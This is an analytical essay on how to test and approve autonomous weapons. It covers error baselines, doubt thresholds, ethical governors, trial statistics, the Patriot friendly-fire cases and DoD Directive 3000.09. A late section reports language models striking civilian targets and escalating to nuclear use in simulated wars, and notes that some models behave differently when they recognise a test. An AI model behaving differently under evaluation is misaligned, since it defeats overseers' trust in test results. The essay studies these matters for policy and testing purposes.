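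Their evidence about soldiers has a gap too, because it includes no error rate. They write that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the Afghan war, whereas Heller later cited an estimate of 70% of civilian deaths for Afghanistan and Iraq together. They also report that friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War, or 77%. Each figure is a share of casualties or losses, and the 77% is so high partly because all other causes, including Iraqi fire, destroyed only eight vehicles. To set a human baseline, officials would also need to know how often soldiers looked at a vehicle or a person and judged correctly, and correct judgments are seldom recorded.

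The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom Trabucco and Heller quote, doubts that machines will come close to human judgment. Their sensors may be able to detect a human being but little more. The law has no definition of a civilian precise enough to write in code, and he thinks the common sense that soldiers use may be impossible to reproduce with any practical amount of computing. The ICRC likewise argues that who is protected depends on people's conduct and intentions in a particular attack. If these critics are right, a human baseline would in effect ban the weapons wherever they would operate among civilians. But it would permit them if the critics are wrong, so critics have good reason to want a separate prohibition.

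### Whether matching people is enough

A machine that made mistakes at the same rate as soldiers, or even a lower rate, could still do more harm, because an army might use it more often. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack civilians in 2% of 500 engagements, or 10 times, while a machine does so in 1% of 5,000 engagements, or 50 times. Officials who set a permitted error rate would therefore also have to limit how often commanders use the weapon, or lower the permitted rate as use increases.

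The human record also includes crimes. A soldier who kills a prisoner can't defend himself by showing that other soldiers do so just as often, so it is hard to see why those killings should lower the standard a manufacturer's weapon has to meet. A fairer baseline would count only the honest mistakes of trained and rested soldiers. One of Arkin's main reasons for optimism is that machines don't get angry, and this baseline would give them much less credit for that.

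The argument on the other side starts from the duty to choose, as far as is feasible, the means of attack that will do least harm to civilians. Trabucco and Heller infer that a state which owns autonomous weapons must use them wherever they would comply with the law better than soldiers. This is a strong argument for a relative standard when a soldier and a machine are both available and both would be lawful. But if both would cause excessive civilian harm, the commander may not use either, even if the machine would cause less.

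Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object to autonomous weapons even on the assumption that machines will follow the law better than people. The law permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but never obliges them to, and soldiers sometimes hold back, as Scharre's sniper team did when it spared the girl with the goats. An autonomous weapon would use all the force the law allows. If the baseline counted only unlawful deaths, a machine could pass and still kill many people whom soldiers would have spared.

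Officials could partly correct for this by counting all deaths, or by setting stricter rules for the weapon than the law requires. Neither would completely satisfy Shany and Shereshevsky, because they regard the freedom to refrain from killing as part of human dignity. A rule that makes a weapon spare all children is not a decision to spare a particular child. For someone who shares their view, no score is high enough, although using a weapon with a good score might still reduce deaths.

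### When the alternative is a bomb

The realistic alternative to an autonomous weapon is often another weapon rather than a soldier. Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilian staff inside and an office building next door. He assumes the centre is important enough for the law to permit up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can use a guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone would kill every soldier. It would probably also kill three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

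Wood argues that the attacker must choose the drone because it achieves the same result with fewer civilian deaths. But if ten civilians were in the building, the drone would misjudge three to five of them, and a soldier who made that many mistakes would be a menace. If a weapon only has to be less harmful than the alternative, a very poor one can pass whenever the alternative is bad enough.

One objection is that the bomb kills civilians because they are near a target, while the drone picks them out and shoots them. Wood replies that the rule of distinction applies to attacks, not weapons. The attacker has directed the drone at the command centre, knows roughly how many civilians will die, and has no more wish to kill them than if he had dropped the bomb. Wood sees the drone as carrying out a process that a person started, as a guided missile does, and not as an agent making its own attack.

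This is convincing for one building, where the attacker can count the civilians beforehand and the walls limit how many people the drone can mistake for soldiers. It is much less convincing if he sends the drone to kill any soldier it finds in a whole district, because he then has no single military objective to direct it at and no good estimate of how many civilians it could mistake for soldiers. Wood himself warns that a weapon without limits of time and place could put large areas at grave risk. He also leaves out other options, such as waiting until the civilian staff go home, so an officer who compares the drone only with the bomb sets the standard too low.

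### In case of doubt

The laws of war also contain a standard that doesn't depend on how well anyone else performs. Article 50 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to consider a person a civilian if there is doubt about their status. The attacker therefore needs evidence that the person is a lawful target.

The rule can make a weapon's task easier. In many civil wars fighters wear no uniform, so neither soldiers nor machines can recognise them when nobody is fighting. Wood says that in such places an attacker must often hold his fire until someone takes a direct part in the hostilities, for example by aiming a rifle at his troops. He thinks software can detect that. Software would struggle to recognise a lookout who reports by mobile phone or someone laying a roadside bomb, although both may be lawful targets. A cautious program would treat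 them as civilians unless it had conclusive evidence. It would miss many fighters, but it would need much less intelligence than a machine that had to work out what everyone in a village was doing.

Article 50 does not specify how much doubt is enough. If the faintest doubt counted, hardly any attack would be lawful. A soldier can apply a vague rule, but an engineer has to give the weapon a number. One way to derive it is to decide how bad the two possible mistakes are. If killing a civilian is *k* times as bad as letting a fighter go, the weapon does least expected harm by attacking only when the probability *p* that the person is a fighter satisfies

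p > k ÷ (k + 1)

If *k* is 19, the weapon needs a probability above 95% that its target is a fighter, and if *k* is 99, it needs one above 99%. No treaty gives a value for *k*, and many people would refuse to choose one, but whoever sets the weapon's threshold has in effect chosen one. A weapon that attacked a thousand people, each with a 95% probability of being a fighter, would kill about fifty people who weren't.

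A required level of certainty has a clear advantage over a required error rate, because it accounts for the share of people present who are combatants. When the 95% classifier from the earlier example labels someone a combatant, the label is right 95% of the time if half the people present are combatants, but only 16% of the time if 1% are. A rule requiring 90% certainty would allow the attack in the first case and forbid it in the second. But the weapon would need a good estimate of the share of combatants, and its scores would have to be accurate probabilities. A recognition model can give matches a score of 0.95 and be right about them much less than 95% of the time.

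The lawyer Emma Breeze wants states to agree on what an attacker must know before striking. Breeze (2023), in *Written evidence submitted to UK Parliament Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee*, calls this an "intelligence standard", using "intelligence" in the military sense of information. She starts from the duty to take all feasible precautions, which means whatever is practically possible in the circumstances, so what the duty requires varies. It doesn't guarantee accurate information or specify how much information is enough or how good it must be.

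In Breeze's example from 2014, the United Nations criticised an Israeli strike that had relied on drone video. The UN told the BBC that the picture was too poor to show some of the trees in the compound, let alone people. It was assuming a minimum image quality that the law doesn't set. Allies also disagree about the standard. American forces have used a test of "positive identification" since the late 1980s, which requires "reasonable certainty" that the target is lawful. Breeze wrote in April 2023 that the American military's manual did not recognise the presumption of civilian status as binding on all states. A British machine built to one standard might therefore be unfit for a joint operation.

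She doesn't propose a percentage, and one of her cases shows why a percentage would not be enough. In 2010 American forces attacked a parliamentary candidate's election convoy in Takhar, in northern Afghanistan. They were after Mohammed Amin, whom they believed to be the Taliban's shadow governor of the region, and were tracking a phone they thought he used under the name Zabet Amanullah. The man with the phone, who was travelling in the convoy, really was called Zabet Amanullah. A district governor said the strike killed ten people. According to Breeze, everyone who investigated the attack and knew those involved concluded that the analysts had mistaken two men for one, but the international force remained certain it had hit the right man.

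The phone's location may have been almost certain, but it didn't show who was carrying the phone. An autonomous weapon given only the phone's number could meet a 99% threshold for finding it and still kill the wrong man. A useful information standard would therefore require separate evidence on each question, such as where the phone is, who is carrying it and whether that person is a lawful target. It would also require at least one source independent of the others. In Amanullah's case, a simple internet search could have corrected the mistake because he had led such a public life.

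For automatic defences, Breeze suggests that when doubt remains, the machine should risk its own destruction rather than a human life. This turns Arkin's point that robots don't need to protect themselves into a requirement. The rule suits a drone on patrol better than a ship's gun, because a gun that holds its fire also risks the crew. Breeze, like Arkin, cites the Vincennes, but she blames the ship's commanders for relying on a system that had misidentified the airliner. On her account, the shootdown also shows the danger of trusting machines, so it is weaker evidence than Arkin suggests for giving them more authority.

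### A machine that checks its own strikes

Arkin did more than compare robots with soldiers. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describe a prototype of software that examines each strike before the weapon fires. Suppose an autonomous aircraft finds a truck near a village:

1. The aircraft's planning software identifies the truck as an ammunition carrier and proposes to strike it.
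2. The governor compares the strike with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the truck is parked in the grounds of a hospital, the governor blocks the strike.
3. It then checks whether an order requires the strike. The absence of a prohibition isn't enough. In a paper for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Arkin writes that a robot, like a soldier, may use lethal force only in support of a mission that someone has given it.
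4. It estimates how much harm the strike would do to civilians and their property and weighs this against the military importance of the truck.
5. If the strike passes every check, the governor permits it. Otherwise it substitutes what the designers call a null response, so the aircraft does not fire. It then notifies the planning software, which can look for another plan, and warns the operator that the strike might have broken a rule.

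A message would also go to military lawyers for later review, Hyman reported in *Communications of the ACM*. Arkin told Hyman he didn't know whether the Pentagon meant to use the design. A companion report, *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009), describes a prototype responsibility adviser for use before a mission and discusses what follows if operators can override the system. An override would let a person correct a mistaken refusal, but also order a strike that the governor had been right to block.

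The governor can only evaluate the strike as the planning software describes it. If that software misclassifies an ambulance as an ammunition carrier, the governor finds no prohibition and finds an order to destroy ammunition carriers. It may also count no civilian casualties, because it classifies the medical crew as soldiers. The strike then passes every check, and the lawyers receive no warning.

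### A machine that can only refuse

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, think Arkin's design attempts too much. They call it "maximally just" because it is meant to reason about everything that is ethically permissible, including proportionality, and they argue that such complicated reasoning creates more chances for fatal errors. They propose "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, which deals only with what a weapon must never attack. People choose the target as usual and give it to the weapon. On the way, the weapon checks for protected symbols such as the red cross, signs of surrender, and places on a stored list of hospitals, schools and religious sites. If it detects one that the planners didn't expect, it holds its fire despite the order.

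Their examples include a missile that hits a Red Cross building and a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses. Breeze discusses a real bridge attack from the Kosovo war, in which a train appeared after the aircrew had released a missile. She thinks an automated system might have saved the train if the system could recognise the duty to call off an attack and had the authority to do so.

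The minimum ability should be much lower for a machine that can only refuse strikes than for one that can decide to kill. Suppose a program recognises a red cross on a vehicle 80% of the time, and officers have mistakenly ordered strikes on 100 marked ambulances. If the program can only refuse, it saves 80 of them. The weapons hit the other 20, as they would have without it. Now suppose the same program controls a weapon that attacks any vehicle on which it sees no protected sign. It would attack 20 of every 100 ambulances it met, although nobody had ordered a strike on any of them, and it would also attack buses, because they don't carry a red cross.

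Failing to find a protective sign is therefore no evidence that someone is a lawful target. Most civilians carry no emblem and have no reason to raise their hands. A weapon that treated them as targets because it found no such sign would reverse the presumption of civilian status. Galliott and Scholz avoid this problem because people choose every target in their proposal, so their argument supports adding a safeguard to a weapon but doesn't support letting the weapon decide whom to kill.

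The safeguard still has drawbacks. A weapon that wrongly refuses may leave soldiers without help when they need it. Officers may also check targets less carefully if they trust the weapon to catch their mistakes. If the weapon recognised 80% of mistaken strikes, the benefit would disappear once officers ordered 500 of them instead of 100, because it would still carry out 100. An army that installs such a program should therefore keep its existing checks.

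Enemies will also try to deceive the weapon, most simply by painting a red cross on an ammunition store, which the law forbids. Galliott and Scholz reply that the weapon responds only to signs the planners did not expect, so planners who already know about a false emblem can order the attack anyway. They add that planners can ask the Red Cross which sites are genuine. Asking helps with buildings but not with a truck painted an hour ago.

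A subtler attack alters an object so that software misclassifies it but people still recognise it. Researchers put marks that looked like ordinary wear on stop signs, and a recognition program classified every one as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. An enemy might hide a real red cross from a weapon in the same way. But the researchers had given their program cropped images, which a weapon in flight would not have. Galliott and Scholz cite a second team, which found that a program that first had to locate the marked sign in the whole picture still recognised it every time. Galliott and Scholz therefore doubt that one trick could work at every angle and distance and in every light, but they accept that the question needs more research.

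Mud can hide a red cross from a weapon's camera as effectively as a clever attack can, and a weapon that misses the cross will carry out its order. The stored list of protected places doesn't depend on the camera, but it can contain its compilers' mistakes. If a weapon over Belgrade in 1999 had carried a list drawn from the same faulty maps that misled the planners, the list would not have stopped it from striking the Chinese embassy.

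## How a system would prove that it meets the standard

Suppose officials require a weapon to recognize at least 99 in 100 surrendering soldiers, and its manufacturer reports that it recognized all 50 surrenders staged in a test. A weapon that recognizes only 98 in 100 would also recognize all 50 more than a third of the time, so the manufacturer needs more trials to show that its weapon meets the standard.

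### How many trials a claim needs

If a weapon makes an error with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. Testers want this chance to be no more than 5%, so that a weapon with an error rate of p seldom passes by luck. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For an error rate of 1%, n comes to just over 298, so the weapon has to get through 299 trials without an error. Testers can then claim with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%.

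| Claimed error rate | Trials needed, all without an error |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |

The 95% means that at most 5% of weapons with an error rate of 1% or more would pass the test. It doesn't mean that a weapon that has passed is 95% likely to be good enough. If manufacturers submitted only bad weapons, every weapon that passed would be bad.

The test can also fail weapons that meet the standard. A weapon that errs 0.5% of the time, half as often as the rule allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without an error. Testers can allow one error and still make the same claim if they run 473 trials, but they have to choose the number of trials beforehand. If a manufacturer can restart the test after each failure, a weapon with a 1% error rate has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

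Showing that a machine is better than people takes far more trials, because testers have to estimate two error rates. Whichever soldiers serve as the baseline, suppose they err 1% of the time and the machine 0.5%. The number of trials for each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. This gives about 4,700 trials for the machine and as many for the soldiers. Testers would expect about 47 errors from the soldiers and 24 from the machine, so the whole comparison depends on a couple of dozen mistakes. If the machine's error rate were 0.9%, each group would need about 148,000 trials.

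These totals cover only one set of conditions. If the standard applies separately to day, dusk and night, to clear weather, rain and smoke, and to open country and towns, there are 18 combinations, and the 1% claim needs 5,382 trials. Few armies could stage that many surrenders with actors. Most trials would have to take place in simulation, and testers would then need evidence that the software responds to simulated soldiers as it does to real ones.

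### Where war breaks the assumptions

The formulas assume that each trial is an independent sample of the situations the weapon will meet in use. Staged trials often resemble one another too closely to be independent. Suppose ten actors each surrender 30 times, and the weapon either always recognises a particular actor's surrender or never does. The 300 trials then provide only as much evidence as ten independent trials, and ten successes show only that the error rate is below about 26%.

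An enemy can also choose the situations a weapon faces. A recognition model might misclassify a vehicle only when its roof has a certain pattern of tape, which would almost never appear in random trials. An enemy who discovers the pattern can put it on every vehicle, raising the error rate from almost zero to almost 100%. Testers can hire people to look for such tricks first, but this gives them a list of weaknesses instead of an error rate. Trials also cannot measure how the system performs in situations that nobody thought to include.

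Identical machines also make the same errors. If 1,000 soldiers each face one difficult decision a day and get 1% of them wrong, they make about ten mistakes a day, mostly for different reasons. A thousand copies of one program could have the same error rate on average but make no mistakes for 99 days and a thousand on the hundredth, when the enemy appears in a new uniform. A commander can notice ten scattered mistakes and correct them, but a thousand simultaneous mistakes may all happen before anyone understands the cause.

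### Patriot in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air defence system, which fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft, failed in a way that a good test record could easily have hidden. In March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, and in April another shot down an American F/A-18. The two shootdowns killed three aircrew. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the F/A-18's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, among the dead. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that in a third incident a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar in response.

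The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, published a short summary of its classified investigation. The board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But the software had misclassified two friendly aircraft, one as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes on radars.

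The board identified three main shortfalls, though it warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes:

- The system for telling friend from foe, in which an aircraft answers a coded radio signal, "performed very poorly". It had already done so in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.
- Patriot, radar aircraft and warships could not reliably share and match what they detected, so a battery could be "very much alone".
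- Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

The automatic procedure would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the nine missiles came during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot shot down two of these aircraft, an error rate of about 0.005% per sortie, which is low enough to meet the strictest claim in the table above. That rate was still too high because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Patriot fired on nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five of these targets was friendly.

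There were even more chances for error because about 60 Patriot units could each observe a passing aircraft. The board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. At one error per 100,000 observations, a million observations would produce about ten errors. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate was below one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 trials without an error.

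SpaceNews reported the summary as a finding that the army had given Patriot too much autonomy. That is a fair reading of the third shortfall, and the board recommended more operator control. But an operator with a faulty identification signal and no link to other radars might also have fired. The exercises had revealed the identification fault before the war, so more testing would not have saved the aircrew unless somebody had acted on the results.

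### A Turing test for morals

Testers can look up whether an aircraft is friendly, but they may not be able to look up whether destroying a radar is worth the risk to the families living below it. Some philosophers have therefore suggested comparing the machine's judgement with a person's. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral version in 2000, in which the judge discusses only moral questions. *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* describes it as a way to judge whether an automated moral agent is a success.

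Allen, Varner and Zinser considered a second version of the test because a machine might talk well and behave badly. In this version, the judge reads descriptions of what a person and a machine did and guesses which is the machine. But the judge could recognise the machine because it behaved better than the person, and it would be odd to fail it for that. So the judge instead picks the one that acted less morally, and the machine passes if the judge doesn't pick it more often than the person. Officers could use this test to compare two accounts of how a guard dealt with an armed man at a checkpoint. They wouldn't need to agree on the worth of each life or military gain, which Asaro thought impossible to fix in advance.

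In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) object that imitating people is the wrong goal. A machine could pass a moral Turing test by deceiving the judge or by reaching acceptable answers through poor reasoning, and since people often behave badly, a machine that equalled them could too. They prefer verification, in which designers would build the machine to represent its norms explicitly so that inspectors could follow how it applied them to a decision.

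Inspecting the rules would work well for something like Arkin's governor, which checks each proposed strike against a list of prohibitions. It would not reveal mistakes by the neural network that supplies the governor with information about what is on the ground, so testers would also have to test how accurately the network identifies things. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Bohn defends that test, and he was still answering critics in 2025.

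### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers have recently tested the judgement of language models by having them make decisions in imaginary wars. Nobody designed these models to control weapons, but the experiments show how much a result depends on the form of the test.

The easiest test is to ask a model for help with a crime. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight models received 322 prompts inviting violations of the laws of war, such as requests for advice on attacking civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of the time, and the best, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, refused more than 98%, but the prompts made the violations obvious.

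GPT-4o did much worse when it could choose its own targets. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had one model at a time play six imaginary nations in an air war that lasted 14 turns. On each turn a nation could take up to three actions from a list of 30, which included messages, strikes on airbases and strikes on hospitals. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models:

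| Model | Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average civilian strikes per run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | About one in six | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About one in three | 1.50 |
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | About two in three | 3.47 |

Drinkall also used past attacks to estimate how many civilians would die in each strike on a civilian or dual-use target (one with both military and civilian uses, such as a railway station). The average estimate rose from 16.5 deaths in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test that stopped after four turns would have made all three models look safer.

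A run could contain up to 252 actions, so LLaMA-3.1's civilian strikes made up about 1.4% of the maximum number of actions. A manufacturer could accurately report the 1.4%, and a critic could accurately report the two-thirds. A standard therefore has to state whether its error rate is per decision, per mission or per war. Drinkall acknowledges that the results may depend on the list of actions, half of which were strikes, and that the study did not compare the models with human players. The list also labelled the hospital as a hospital, so the simulations tested whether a model would spare a hospital but not whether it could recognise one.

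Testing proportionality requires someone to decide which attacks would be excessive. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, annotated by experts in military law. Some involved human shields or military targets beside protected buildings. The study measured how often nine models' recommendations obeyed the law. The leading closed models mostly complied, but small models that could run on equipment in the field had violation rates approaching 70%. This is a problem for weapons designers because a small drone can carry only a small model. Asking models to reason step by step reduced violations. A high score shows agreement with the experts' judgement of what was proportionate.

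*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how models behave under pressure from an opponent. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns, each playing against the other two and against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and then chose at the same time from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

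GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between games. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of games without a deadline but in every game with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. GPT-5.2 also reached all-out nuclear war twice, but both times the simulation had randomly replaced its choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

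Claude never reached all-out war, but this is limited evidence of restraint because the sample is small. The percentages imply that each model made 14 appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself. Even if those appearances were independent, the formula for trials without an error gives a true rate of all-out war of up to about 19%.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected far more answers for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They put 151 written scenarios to eight models, varied the countries and the wording, and asked every question five times, producing 380,560 responses. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea. These choices may sometimes have been sensible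 strategy, but the benchmark has no correct answers to compare them with.

All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. Part of this variation comes from a setting that makes models' word choice partly random, and Jensen and colleagues also shuffled the order of the options each time. Engineers can reduce the randomness, but a model can still be sensitive to details that should not matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave models the same nine rounds of an escalating crisis and changed only the language of the final decision. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour during testing may not continue in use.

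### The halting problem

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) argues that no amount of testing or improvement could produce a machine that always makes the moral choice. The argument is based on Turing's result that no general method can tell whether any given program will eventually stop.

In one thought experiment, an engineer with a criminal past delivers new software for a railway switch, along with its complete code. The software may be harmless, or some rare input may make it send a train into a group of workers. A robot has to release her if the code is safe and detain her if it isn't. The code fully determines the right choice, yet no program can make that choice correctly for every piece of software she might deliver.

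The proof starts from the halting problem. Suppose a program H could always determine whether another program would stop. An engineer could use H to build a program D, which reads the text of any program and runs H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D then runs forever if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no". If D is given its own text and stops, H must have output "no", which was wrong. If D runs forever, H must have output "yes", which was also wrong. Therefore, no such H can exist.

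The same limit applies to the railway software. For any program B, the engineer can write switch software that imitates B for one step per character of the software's input, and that endangers the workers if and only if B stops within those steps. Some input therefore endangers the workers exactly when B eventually stops. A robot that could always recognise dangerous switch software could then solve the halting problem, even though the switch software itself always finishes quickly.

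Englert and colleagues then give a military version, in which drones land on suspicious vehicles, inspect their autopilots and must use deadly force if, and only if, the software is malicious. The theorem proves that every such drone will misjudge some possible program or fail to reach a decision about it. It doesn't prove that the drone will encounter such a program, and Englert and colleagues concede that these cases may be rare and contrived. Most targeting decisions also don't involve judging arbitrary software, so the halting problem wouldn't explain why a weapon failed to recognise raised hands in smoke.

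The proof also assumes that programs can use unlimited memory. A real controller has a fixed amount, so it can be in only a finite number of states. If it runs for long enough without new input, it must either stop or return to an earlier state, and a deterministic program that returns to an earlier state will repeat itself forever. A larger computer could in principle run the program on every input up to a given length until it stopped or repeated a state. In practice this may take far too long, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states. The obstacle for bounded systems is therefore computing time, which engineers can reduce by writing simpler programs.

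They can also make a machine cautious, so that it acts only if it can prove within a set time that the action is allowed. A cautious drone would still make mistakes, because it would sometimes leave a malicious autopilot running and let people die in the crash, but officials could decide which kind of mistake they would rather accept.

Englert and colleagues oppose developing these weapons, but they recommend a way to check them. The manufacturer would supply the program, an exact specification, and a computer-checkable proof that the program meets it. Undecidability doesn't prevent this, because the manufacturer only has to prove something about one program. Such a proof might show that a weapon never fires outside its permitted area, provided its position readings are correct. But nobody knows how to specify a surrendering soldier in terms of camera pixels, so checking that the weapon can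 recognize one would still require trials.

They also worry that a government could use the theorem to excuse a wrongful killing as a provably unavoidable exception. The excuse would fail, because the theorem doesn't show that any particular killing was unavoidable.

### When a test result expires

A test result applies to one version of a weapon in one set of conditions. The American directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, requires further testing after changes, but testers still have to decide how much to repeat. A sensible rule is to void the results that the change could affect:

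| Change | Results that no longer count |
|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the recognition model on new data | All recognition results, including those for objects missing from the new data |
| They compress the model to fit a smaller computer | All results for recognition and judgement |
| They fit a new camera or aircraft | Results for recognition and steering |
| They change the score that counts as a match | Error rates, though testers can recalculate these from recorded scores |
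| They update the list of protected sites | Checks of the list only |
| The enemy changes uniforms, camouflage or tactics | Results for every task the change makes harder |
| Many civilians arrive | The expected share of wrong attacks, even if the error rates stay the same |

Retraining voids so much of the earlier evidence because it can change a neural network's responses to objects that the retraining wasn't meant to cover. A model that has learned to recognise a new tank may have become worse at recognising ambulances. Li and colleagues found that compressing a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely, severely degraded its performance. Removing part of the information about a scenario had the same effect, so a result obtained with full information shouldn't count for a weapon that may lose its data link.

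For language models, the list should also include changes to the instructions, the language and the time available. Officials who approved GPT-5.2 after watching it play Payne's games without deadlines would have learned little about how it behaved under deadlines.

After each change, testers can run a regression test, which repeats earlier tests on the new version to check that what used to work still does. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reports that the US Army's user test of one Patriot software update took about eight months, from May 2012 to January 2013, and ended with a second regression test. Ukrainian engineers retrain drone software on recent combat data, and the enemy would have changed its camouflage again before a test that long finished.

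Recorded scenes make retesting much faster, because a computer can run thousands of them in an afternoon. But if developers see the scenes, or even just receive a score after every attempt, they will gradually fit the software to the test. An independent tester would need to keep the scenes secret and replace them regularly. Forbidding updates would be unsafe, because the old version performs worse as the enemy changes. A workable compromise is to let soldiers use a new version at once, but have a person choose every target until that version passes the test.

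A wrong attack should also lead officials to reassess whether the weapon meets the standard. If a weapon completes 299 trials without an error and then makes one in its first 20 attacks, its combined record is one error in 319. Supporting the claim of an error rate below 1% would then take 473 trials with no more than one error. Officials could suspend the weapon's authority to attack while they find out what happened. In 2003, the first mistaken Patriot shootdown came in March and the second in April.

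## Who decides that a weapon is good enough

Someone has to approve a weapon before its first attack, and someone must be able to suspend it after a wrong one. In the United States, three senior Pentagon officials decide whether to approve any new autonomous weapon that doesn't fit an exemption. They follow Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. In a Department of Defense news report, an official called the new version "a clarification, not a major change".

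The directive creates a review. Readers often mistake it for a ban, or for a promise that a person will approve every attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the 2012 version was neither, and the same is true of the 2023 version.

### Three signatures, twice

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires this senior review before formal development and again before fielding, when the weapon becomes available for real operations. For smaller programmes, formal development begins after the preliminary design review.

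| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations show that they can, with the actual controls, training and tactics |
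| Limits and monitoring | The weapon will finish its attacks within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask an operator | Someone is monitoring for changes in the setting, the data and the use that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests that include enemy countermeasures | The tests have taken place, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves |
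| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

The officials who sign the approval all work for the department that wants the weapon. A working group of lawyers, testers and military staff advises them, and its members must be federal employees or serving members of the armed forces. The Pentagon's director of operational testing approves the test plans of the largest programmes and judges whether their weapons have met the testing standards, but does not sign the approval. If the weapon is urgently needed, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but not the testing or the legal review.

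Many weapons never reach these officials. Applied to examples from earlier sections, the directive works like this:

| Weapon | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | None, because the directive does not apply to mines |
| HARM missile fired at a radar that staff have already approved | No senior review, because a person selected the target and the missile is only "semi-autonomous" |
| Phalanx gun on a crewed warship | No senior review, because it is a supervised defence against objects |
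| An American weapon like Harpy | Senior review, because people have chosen only a type of target |
| A machine that may shoot people at a checkpoint | Senior review, even with a guard supervising it, because the exemption for defences covers only objects |

Aircraft count as objects here, so the exemption for Phalanx still allows it to kill a pilot. Supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels from attack by objects are also exempt, as are weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects. An exempt weapon must still pass tests and a legal review, and officials must record twice why it is exempt.

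A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if its makers *intend* it to attack only targets that an operator has selected. A drone whose pilot marks a truck on a screen qualifies, even if the same camera and software could find a truck without the pilot. A declared second mode in which the drone searches for targets on its own would trigger the review, but an undeclared ability to do so might not. The working group advises on whether a weapon needs the review only when one of the services or agencies asks, and Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that it was unclear who makes that decision.

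It is also unclear how often the review takes place. According to a 2019 congressional report cited by Human Rights Watch, no weapon was known to have gone through it. In January 2023 a Pentagon official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual systems. CSIS calls the process "incredibly rigorous", and its written requirements are demanding, but outsiders can't tell whether it has ever stopped a weapon or whether developers design weapons to fit the exemptions.

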